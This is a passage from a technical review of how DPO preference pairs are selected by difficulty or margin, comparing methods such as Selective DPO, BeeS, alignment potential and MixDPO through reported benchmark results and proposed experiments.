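| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both come from Llama-3.1-8B, so they have the same architecture and pre-training. The Tulu model had only supervised fine-tuning after that, while Meta had also trained the Instruct model on preferences. The Tulu model scored 5.3 points lower after training on hard prompts than after training on easier ones. For the Instruct model the difference was only 0.5 points, which is smaller than the spread between the three runs on easier prompts.

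Xiao and colleagues describe the Instruct model as having greater capacity. If so, capacity depends on training and cannot be determined from the parameter count. Developers could then make a model more tolerant of hard prompts without making it larger.

The two models still largely agreed on which prompts were hard. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.68, and of the roughly 15,000 prompts in each model's hardest quarter, more than 9,000 were in both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. This resembles the weaker form of the capacity claim, in which models share a ranking but differ in how much of it they can use. However, while the hard prompts were less useful than easier ones for two of the three models, they did not make any of the three worse than before DPO.

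Xiao and colleagues also tried to improve the training pairs for hard prompts in the Tulu model. They drew 20 candidate answers instead of 5, or took the chosen answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither change did better than ordinary training on all prompts, and in one setting the answers from the larger model cut the length-controlled win rate from 34.4% to 26.1%. They see this as further evidence that the model's capacity is the limit. But answers from a much stronger model are unlike what the smaller one would write, which can make DPO less effective. The failure therefore does not show that the prompts were too difficult.

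### LoRA rank as a measure of capacity

Researchers can also vary capacity without changing the pre-trained model, by changing the rank used in LoRA. The rank is the width of the matrices that LoRA trains, and it determines how many parameters training can adjust. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned for each condition. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters at first learned as quickly as high-rank ones, then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. Because prior knowledge was the same at every rank, this comparison isolates the effect of capacity better than one between models of different sizes.

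Rank may matter little for preference data, though, because the labels contain little information. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, Thinking Machines estimates that each answer provides about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in such runs.

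By the same reasoning, the labels in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k contain at most 7,000 bits, while the Mistral-7B adapters have 42 million parameters. DPO also learns from the text of the responses, which adds information beyond the labels. Even so, a lack of room to store the preferences is unlikely to be the cause of the harm. If capacity is the problem, the more likely limit is what the underlying model can recognise, such as whether a sum is correct.

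Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a formal version of the storage limit. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r cannot fit every possible set of labels on n examples once

n > r(d + k − r)

For a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the limit is 8,191 examples at rank 1 and about 131,000 at rank 16. The Argilla dataset is smaller than even the rank-1 limit, and LoRA usually adapts many matrices. Below the limit, the theorem gives no reason to expect a shortage of capacity, although it does not guarantee that an adapter can memorise the labels.

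Related experiments confirm that the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to what a model learns from preferences:

- In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), DPO reached a lower loss with an adapter in the middle layers than with one of equal size spread across all layers. Using about three times as many parameters made no clear difference.
- *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trained adapters for a text-embedding model on 750 preference examples. Accuracy peaked at 68.7% at rank 16 and fell to 63.8% at rank 64, although each result comes from a single run.
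- *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank 1 was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model safer while preserving its reasoning.

None of them sorted the data by difficulty, so they do not show whether a higher rank lets a model use harder pairs.

### Isolating capacity

Steele also proposes a way to find wrong labels by comparing adapters. A high-rank adapter can memorise a mislabelled example that a low-rank one cannot fit, so a large difference in training loss suggests an error. On a news-classification dataset, the method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91.1%. It would work less well on preference pairs if some correct pairs needed more capacity, because these would show the same difference. Held-out pairs could separate the two cases, because a model that has learned to check sums will do better on new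 pairs with sums, whereas memorising random errors does not help with new examples.

The test outlined earlier, which trains models of several sizes on difficult pairs with confirmed labels, should also keep as much else constant as possible. The models would need the same pre-training data, as in the Pythia family, and the same set of difficult pairs. Each model would train on the same easy pairs plus one of these additions:

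1. More easy pairs.
2. The difficult pairs with correct labels.
3. The same difficult pairs with the labels swapped.

The additions should be equally large, and the learning rate and β should be tuned separately for every combination of size and data. For each model, let H_correct be the score with the first addition minus the score with the second, and H_wrong the score with the first minus the score with the third. These are the costs of the difficult pairs with correct and with wrong labels. Greater resistance to noise should make H_wrong smaller in large models, and might lower H_correct as well. The capacity claim predicts a larger fall in H_correct:

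H_correct(small) − H_correct(large) > H_wrong(small) − H_wrong(large)

Suppose that training on correctly labeled difficult pairs lowers the small model's score by 3 points and doesn't affect the large model's, while wrong labels lower the small model's score by 5 points and the large model's by 4. The large model then loses 3 fewer points than the small one from difficult pairs but only 1 fewer from wrong labels, so better resistance to noise would not account for the whole improvement.

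The comparison would still not show whether the larger model benefits from its size or from what it learned in pre-training. To find out, researchers could take two copies of the small model and teach one the missing skill, such as addition, before DPO. If the difficult pairs then harmed only the untaught copy, the cause would be a gap in its knowledge that training can fill. If they harmed both copies equally, even though the taught one had learned the skill, the missing skill would not be the cause.

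## Experiments that compare easy subsets with difficult ones

In the removal experiments, the models that trained on fewer pairs also trained for fewer steps. Studies that compare subsets of equal size avoid this problem, but their findings conflict on which subset is best. Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins, while Qi and colleagues keep those with the smallest. Huang and colleagues prefer pairs whose two responses score clearly differently under a reward model but not under the language model.

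### Keeping the largest margins

Deng and colleagues argue that noisy labels shrink a model's preferences, and they base their selection method, BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), on this argument. BeeS combines an external margin from a reward model with an implicit margin from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained by DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The two margins were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones.

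BeeS limits each margin m to a range from L to U and turns it into a rough probability that the label is right, p = (m − L)/(U − L). It then combines the two probabilities:

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two values of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent.

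In their first experiment, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on sets of 2,000 pairs from three datasets: Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
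| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave much worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets. Since a negative implicit margin means a high validation loss, this supports removing the pairs that Gao and colleagues rank as most difficult. But on TL;DR, the easiest pairs by the same measure also did worse than random pairs, by almost 16 points. One possible reason is that an implicit margin adds up differences over every word, so long responses can produce large margins, while the judge was told to look for concise summaries.

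The second experiment used 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, and a larger model, Llama-3-8B. It tested two versions of the model, a base version with only supervised fine-tuning and an instruction-tuned version. One dataset was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, has the same prompts, but the instruction-tuned model generated the responses and a reward model ranked them. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

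| Pairs used for training | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| 10% with similar responses | 13.9 | 28.2 | 11.1 | 35.0 |
| 10% with largest external margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| 10% with largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
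| 10% chosen by BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Full dataset | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points and training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1. In raw win rate, its lead over the full dataset was 3.6 to 4.0 points. Deng and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so the smallest of these leads could be due to chance. One kind of difficulty did little harm, as the row for similar responses shows. Pairs with similar responses beat random pairs in three of the four settings. Deng and colleagues included them to test the idea that hard, nearly matching responses teach a model more.

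They then tried BeeS on three other instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Before DPO | Full dataset | 10% chosen by BeeS | Gain over full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.3 | 39.7 | 46.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 0.2 |

The results for the two Qwen models fit the claim that larger models can use more of the data. Discarding 90% of the pairs helped the smaller model considerably and barely changed the larger one's score, although the larger model's raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. This is only weak support because there were two sizes and one run for each, and the same pattern would appear if the larger model were more resistant to wrong labels.

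### How quickly models learn the negative pairs

Deng and colleagues also compared the training loss on the subsets of 2,000 pairs. It fell as quickly on pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the largest positive margins, but levelled off at a higher value on pairs with margins near zero. The pattern was similar across datasets.

This is evidence against the simplest reading of the capacity claim. If the pairs at the bottom of the ranking were too difficult for the model to learn, its loss on them should have fallen slowly or not at all, but it learned them easily. The pairs with margins near zero better fit the description of being too difficult to learn, yet they did much less damage. On UltraFeedback, they lowered the win rate by 6 points compared with random pairs, while the most negative pairs lowered it by 46.

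A subtler version of the capacity claim still holds, in which a model with limited capacity fits difficult pairs by learning the wrong rule. If the model in the one-parameter example trained only on pairs in which the better organised response contains a wrong sum, it would quickly learn to prefer disorganised responses. Its loss would fall as fast as on easy pairs, but it would have learned nothing about arithmetic. Wrong labels would have the same effect. A fast fall in loss therefore shows only that the model found a rule that fits the pairs, which may not be the rule the raters used. As with memorised labels, testing the model on new pairs would show which rule it had learned.

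### Keeping the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues selected the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins, for the reasons about gradients and uncertainty discussed earlier. They scored the pairs with a Llama-3-8B model that had already gone through several rounds of preference training, then used DPO to train a different model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o.

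| Dataset | Pairs | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The difficult pairs beat random ones on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each gap is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate, about 1.4 points, so no one comparison is convincing, although all four point the same way. The study also did not train on the 10% of pairs with the highest margins. It therefore shows that difficult pairs can be slightly better than random ones, and leaves open whether easy pairs would have been better still. (It did include a version of Selective DPO, which the next section discusses.)

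A random tenth of the data gave most of the benefit. Qi and colleagues report a win rate of 2.6% for Tulu-3-8B-SFT before DPO, and training on random pairs produced 91–95% of the gain from training on difficult pairs. The starting score is puzzling because Xiao and colleagues measured 18.1% for the same model. Differences in the evaluation may explain this, but they also make it hard to tell how much of the gain reflects better preferences.

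Qi and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B as a reward model on each subset and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Results in the "Reasoning" category contrasted with those in "Chat-Hard", which contains difficult comparisons between chat responses.

| Dataset | Chat-Hard: lowest-margin 10% | Chat-Hard: random 10% | Chat-Hard: full dataset | Reasoning: lowest-margin 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: full dataset |
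|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | 77.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

With Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% after training on the full dataset to 61.4% after training on the difficult pairs. It was almost as low with random pairs, so the drop came mainly from losing 90% of the data. With RLHFlow, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points with random pairs but by 7.4 with difficult ones, so the choice of pairs caused most of the drop. On hard chat comparisons, difficult pairs gave higher accuracy than random ones for all four datasets, by 1.6 to 13.6 points.

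On SHP, keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins gave an overall RewardBench score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. The low score at 5% is probably not due to a shortage of data, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 difficult pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. The pairs with the very lowest margins may be harmful even under this method, and adding less extreme pairs may dilute their effect. A random 5% of SHP would have been a useful control.

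Changing the scoring model made little difference, with overall scores between 74.9% and 75.9% across three models on the Skywork data. Selecting the longest pairs instead of the most difficult ones gave 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the usual method. Length could therefore account for about a quarter of the method's gain over random selection.

### Alignment potential

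Huang and colleagues started from the idea that a perfectly trained model's implicit margin would equal the true difference in reward. The gap between the two therefore shows how much a model still has to learn from a pair. Since the true reward is unknown, they use a reward model in its place, and define alignment potential as

alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

In one of their pairs, the prompt is whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The reward model scores the chosen response 10.3 and the rejected one 3.4, so the external margin is 6.9. The implicit rewards are −1.4 and −7.7, so the implicit margin is 6.3. The alignment potential is only 0.6 because the language model already separates the responses almost as strongly as the reward model does.

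The absolute values matter when the two margins have opposite signs. In the mislabelled pair above, the external margin is 6.2 and the implicit margin is −5.5. Subtracting without absolute values gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average, which would rank a mislabelled pair among the most valuable examples. With absolute values, the result is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 check pairs chosen each way, and GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often when the selection used absolute values.

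Alignment potential therefore gives low scores to pairs that the language model ranks by a wide margin, whether the ranking matches the label or contradicts it. It favours pairs with an implicit margin near zero, provided that the reward model scores the two responses very differently. This condition excludes pairs of nearly equal responses.

Implicit margins are all zero before training, so in practice Huang and colleagues replace them with the difference between the responses' SimPO scores. They also depart from the formula by rescaling the two margins and tuning how much weight each receives.

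They tested the method by selecting 40% of the pairs, or about 24,000, and training instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by large external margins or only by small implicit margins also beat random selection, but by less. The method still outperformed these alternatives when Gemma was trained with DPO instead of SimPO.

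The advantage was less consistent on newly generated data. Huang and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, then added 10,000 more. The extra pairs were either unselected pairs from other UltraFeedback prompts or pairs selected by alignment potential from prompts that the model had rewritten. With SimPO, the length-controlled win rate was 43.8% for the selected pairs and 35.8% for the unselected ones. With DPO, the rates were almost the same, at 42.8% for the selected pairs and 42.7% for the unselected ones.

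Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap reaches a given level of error in less than half as many steps as random sampling. The proof gives every response its own adjustable parameter and assumes the preferences follow the true reward. It therefore covers neither limited capacity nor mislabelled data, the two proposed reasons for avoiding such pairs.

### Difficulty measured by word frequency

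*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also favours difficult examples. It weights each token (a word or part of a word) by its frequency across all the chosen responses minus its frequency across all the rejected ones, so tokens typical of chosen responses get positive weights and those typical of rejected responses get negative ones. For each training example, it multiplies these weights by the log-probabilities that the untrained model gives to the tokens, averaged over the response, and sums the results. A low total means that the model does not yet favour the vocabulary of chosen responses. DEFT keeps the 5% of examples with the lowest totals.

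The experiments used Llama-3-8B and the HH data. Training with DPO on the selected 5%, with the same word-frequency score added to the loss, raised the average score given by a separate reward model from 57.7 to 61.6. On a version of the data with an extra ChatGPT response for each prompt, the average rose from 70.6 to 72.7, and selection alone raised it to 72.4. But the harmlessness score on that version fell from 74.2 to 71.5.

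Zhu and colleagues also selected the same number of examples to which the model already assigned high probability, but training on these gave a score of only 64.3. Such examples are not necessarily easy, because a model can assign high probability to both responses in a pair and still rank them wrongly. Training on examples chosen by a filter designed for supervised fine-tuning gave 70.5. The main comparison did not include a random 5% of the data, so it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing difficult examples and how much from training on less data.

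### Random selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the model writes new responses during training, and a judge labels some of the resulting pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with active selection, which tries to pick the most informative pairs to label. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, three random seeds and several judges.

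On the harmlessness data, random and active selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher rate for all three models, including 85.1% against 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection took about 20 times as long per round of training.

The active method first picks the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. Because it combines uncertain prompts with clear-cut pairs, it is not a straightforward test of difficulty.

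The main advantage of active selection was stability. With two of the weaker judges, some runs on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points, while active selection left it nearly unchanged. In one run that Oh and colleagues describe, the model's replies got shorter until all of them were empty, yet the judge chose them over the original model's replies more than 70% of the time. Comparing subsets with a single judge can miss this kind of failure.

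Deng and colleagues did find a benefit from selection in a similar setting. They used BeeS to keep 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each of three rounds of new responses, and the final length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 44.5% to 48.5%. BeeS can reject doubtful labels because it selects pairs after a reward model has scored both responses. This may explain part of the difference from active selection, which takes place before any labels exist.

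### Four pairs under four rules

The following invented example shows how the rules give different results on the same data. All margins are on the same scale, and every implicit margin comes from the same language model.

| Pair | Description | External margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The chosen response is clearly better, and the model knows it | +4 | +4 |
| B | The chosen response has the right sum, which the model cannot check | +5 | 0 |
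| C | The rater swapped the labels | −3 | −4 |
| D | The responses are almost equally good | +1 | +0.5 |

Suppose each rule keeps two pairs. For BeeS, the margin range runs from −2, the lower limit Deng and colleagues use, to an assumed upper limit of +6.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO: highest implicit margin | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | A and D |
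| BeeS: highest combined probability | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | A and B |
| Lowest implicit margin | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | B and C |
| Highest alignment potential | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 | B and D |

Each rule keeps a different set. Only Selective DPO discards B, the correct pair that requires a missing skill. BeeS keeps B because the external margin supports its label, but it would drop B if it could keep only one pair. Qi and colleagues' rule is the only one that keeps C, the mislabelled pair.

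A good result for BeeS or alignment potential is therefore weak evidence for excluding pairs like B, because the result could come from excluding pairs like C. The external margin also adds knowledge that the language model may lack, and Selective DPO has no such source.

### Why the results conflict

Huang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues can favour "difficult" data without contradicting Selective DPO because they measure difficulty differently. But the results of Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues conflict even though both rank pairs by the signed implicit margin. A negative margin means that the scoring model's ranking of the two responses contradicts the label. If more than 10% of pairs have negative margins, the lowest-margin 10% are all negative. This is probably true of UltraFeedback, since even dedicated reward models' rankings matched only about three quarters of its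 labels in the test mentioned earlier. Yet on UltraFeedback, negative pairs lowered the win rate by 46 points in one study, while the lowest-margin pairs raised it by about one point in the other.

Both studies used UltraFeedback, so differences in label noise between datasets cannot be the whole explanation either. But the studies may have used different versions of the dataset. Qi and colleagues describe the rejected response as the lowest-scored of the four, whereas Afzali and colleagues describe it as one picked at random from the three not chosen. Pairing the best response with the worst would leave fewer wrong labels than pairing it with a random one.

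The scoring models are a more likely cause. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on pairs from the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin marks a pair that contradicts most of that dataset, and training only on such pairs would teach the opposite preferences. The scoring model of Qi and colleagues was trained on other data. A negative margin may then mean only that the model and the dataset reflect different preferences, and the pair can still be consistent with the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues compared three scoring models, but the comparison cannot confirm or rule out this explanation because none of the three was trained specifically on the dataset it scored.

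Subset size probably also contributes. Deng and colleagues took 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, about 3% of the dataset, while Qi and colleagues took 10%, which includes less extreme pairs. The sharp drop on SHP between the lowest 10% and the lowest 5% suggests that the worst pairs are at the very end of the ranking. If so, a filter might get most of the benefit by removing a few per cent of the data, far less than the 50% that Selective DPO discards from UltraFeedback.

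The effect of β on difficult subsets is still unknown, but a low value can cause training on easy subsets to break down. Deng and colleagues used 0.1 in most experiments. When they lowered it to 0.01, the value that Gao and colleagues use, 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS from the model's own responses worked about as well as the full dataset. But two passes over 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large external or implicit margins made two models produce repetitive or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In Mistral-7B, the easy pairs caused likelihood displacement, with the log-probability of the chosen responses dropping from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. A lower learning rate or a single pass prevented the breakdown.

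The judge is unlikely to have reversed the result on UltraFeedback, because both studies used models from the GPT-4 family, but it can affect the size of the differences. For the 2,000-pair subsets, Deng and colleagues compared answers with those of text-davinci-003 rather than GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2 baseline, because the older, weaker model showed differences between training sets more clearly.

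A direct test would rank the examples in UltraFeedback by implicit margin twice, once using a scoring model trained on UltraFeedback and once using one trained on other preferences, and split each ranking into ten equal groups. Researchers could then train the same model on each group, and on a random tenth for comparison, keeping β and the judge the same. If training on the lowest-margin group harmed the model only under the first ranking, the choice of scoring model would explain the conflict. If it did harm under both, the small advantage that Qi and colleagues found would need another explanation, such as chance or different training settings.

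## Re-runs of the validation-loss filter, and alternatives to discarding

Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 points over ordinary DPO. Two other teams ran it as a baseline for their own methods, and neither found a gain of that size after correcting for answer length, although both tests have serious weaknesses. Other researchers keep most or all of the difficult pairs and change how the model learns from them. Their results help show whether the harm comes from the pairs themselves or from how DPO uses them.

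### Selective DPO with a different judge

Pang and colleagues compared Selective DPO with ordinary DPO on three datasets, using GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. On UltraFeedback, they ranked the pairs by the validation losses published by Gao and colleagues. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

| Model and training data | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
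|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8 | 30.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7 | 5.5 or 3.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | 12.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 20.3 | 1.1 | 19.5 | 3.3 |

For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the filter nearly doubled the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled one, so the gain seems to come from longer answers. In the original comparison, the filtered model's two rates were less than half a point apart. The filter made almost no difference on Arena-Hard, where Llama-3-8B scored 20.5% with it and 20.4% without it, and Mistral-7B scored 10.2% and 10.0%. In the original comparison, the filter raised these scores by 8.2 and 6.6 points.

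The paper reports two raw win rates for Mistral-7B, 5.47% in its main results and 3.73% in its list of standard errors. DPO's score falls between them. The lower figure is probably right, because the listed standard error of 0.67 points matches a win rate of 3.73% on 805 prompts, while 5.47% would give 0.80.

The same check casts doubt on the two highest scores for Llama-3-8B. Selective DPO's raw win rate of 30.4% implies a standard error of 1.62 points, but the paper lists 1.76. For MixDPO, the method Pang and colleagues propose, a win rate of 36.7% implies a standard error of 1.70, but the paper lists 0.92. The standard errors for the other methods match their win rates, so the win rate and standard error listed for each of these two may come from different runs.

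The change of judge matters even more. For DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues evaluated the models that Meng and colleagues had released instead of training new ones. Meng and colleagues' scores are also the baselines in the original comparison, so the same models have length-controlled win rates from both judges.

| Released model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
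| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 21.5 | 4.3 |

SimPO scored higher than DPO under the first judge and lower under the second. Neither model had changed, so the new evaluation may also explain why Selective DPO didn't beat DPO. Answer length may be part of the reason. In the original comparison, the Llama-3-8B SFT model had a raw win rate of 4.6% and a length-controlled win rate of 6.2%. In the new one, the rates were 10.2% and 3.7%. Either the models wrote longer answers this time or GPT-4.1 rewards length more than the first judge did.

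The other three comparisons avoid some of these problems but have their own. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Pang and colleagues trained all the models themselves, and the filter beat DPO on both measures. In 805 comparisons, the filter had 45 raw wins and DPO had 29. However, they used the learning rate that Gao and colleagues had chosen for this model, which may have favoured the filter. On the Argilla data, both methods left Llama-3-8B with a lower length-controlled win rate than its SFT version, so this compares two runs that taught the model little. Training also took two passes through the data, instead of the one used in the original experiments.

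The result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct looks like a failed run. The model won nine of 805 comparisons (1.1%), while DPO on the same data won more than 160. Pang and colleagues do not say how they ranked the training pairs, which contain the model's own responses. The filter itself could still have caused the failure, since Deng and colleagues also saw training on easy pairs break down when β was low.

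Pang and colleagues also tested knowledge and reasoning on six standard benchmarks. Llama-3-8B averaged 62.1% with both the filter and ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B averaged 56.1% with the filter and 56.8% with ordinary DPO. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Mistral scored 46.0% on it with the filter and 53.1% with ordinary DPO.

### Selective DPO with a tenth of the data

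Qi and colleagues included Selective DPO, under the name SDPO, in their comparison of 10% subsets. Its length-controlled win rate matched that of random selection on SHP, at 16.6%, and was lower by 0.8 points on UltraFeedback, 0.5 on RLHFlow and 2.1 on Skywork. Only the Skywork difference exceeds the standard error of a single win rate. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the same subsets, SDPO had a higher overall RewardBench score than random selection on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

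It is unclear what Qi and colleagues ran as SDPO. In their appendix, they describe it as choosing pairs with "large policy margin and low reward model uncertainty", but Selective DPO uses no reward model and does not measure uncertainty. If "policy margin" means the implicit margin, the ranking could still be close to one by validation loss. They also say that SDPO requires repeated model training, as one would expect for a method with reference models.

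Even a faithful version would not have tested the recommended filter, which keeps half of UltraFeedback. But keeping so little data cannot fully explain the result, because Deng and colleagues kept only the tenth of UltraFeedback with the largest implicit margins and still beat random selection by 7 points.

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) presents a different method with the same name, Selective-DPO, which selects individual tokens within responses and keeps the pairs. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 13.4% to 22.5%. Because the method keeps the pairs, this result is not a replication and doesn't show whether difficult pairs should be removed.

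### A filter that drops both extremes

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests a related filter and includes a control that the original removal experiments lacked. The filter estimates each preference pair's influence, which is how much a training step on that pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set of preferences. It keeps pairs with moderate influence and discards those with the highest or lowest influence.

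Calculating influence exactly took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs, even with a model of one billion parameters. The paper therefore replaces it with two scores that are faster to compute. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The filter, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both scores fall in the middle of their ranges.

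The table shows length-controlled win rates, in per cent, for models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each model is compared with its own SFT version on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Random subset | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 76.4 |
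| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 85.2 |

The filter beat a random subset of the same size for every model, so a shorter training run does not explain its advantage. This makes it more plausible that the gains in the original removal experiments also came from the choice of pairs. But LossDiff-IRM discards the easiest pairs along with the hardest, and the results do not show which of the two removals helped.

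The three Pythia models also offer a rough check on the capacity claim. The filter's gain over training on all pairs grew as the models got smaller, from 9.0 points to 10.3 and then 11.7, as the claim predicts. Its gain over the random subsets, however, was largest for the biggest model, at 12.0 points, and about 8.4 for the other two. The check is rough because the trend depends on the baseline and the filter kept a different share of the pairs for each model.

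In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B trained on only the discarded pairs beat the SFT model 64.3% of the time on UltraFeedback test prompts, compared with 77.6% after training on all pairs and 84.0% after training on the selected ones. The discarded pairs were less useful than the selected ones but still improved the model on balance. The easiest of them may account for all of that improvement.

### MixDPO

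MixDPO keeps every pair but ignores the rejected response when the two ratings are close. For a pair with rating gap g, a threshold τ and a chosen response of T tokens, the loss is

if g ≥ τ: −log σ(m)

if g < τ: −(1/T) · Σ log π(next token of y⁺ given x and the tokens before it)

The first line is the DPO loss and the second is the ordinary SFT loss. Pang and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.5, so 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, about 12%, are trained with the SFT loss. Training starts with DPO on the pairs with the largest gaps, continues down to the threshold, and ends with SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. Since the SFT loss falls only when the chosen response becomes more probable, these remaining pairs cannot cause likelihood displacement in the way they can under DPO.

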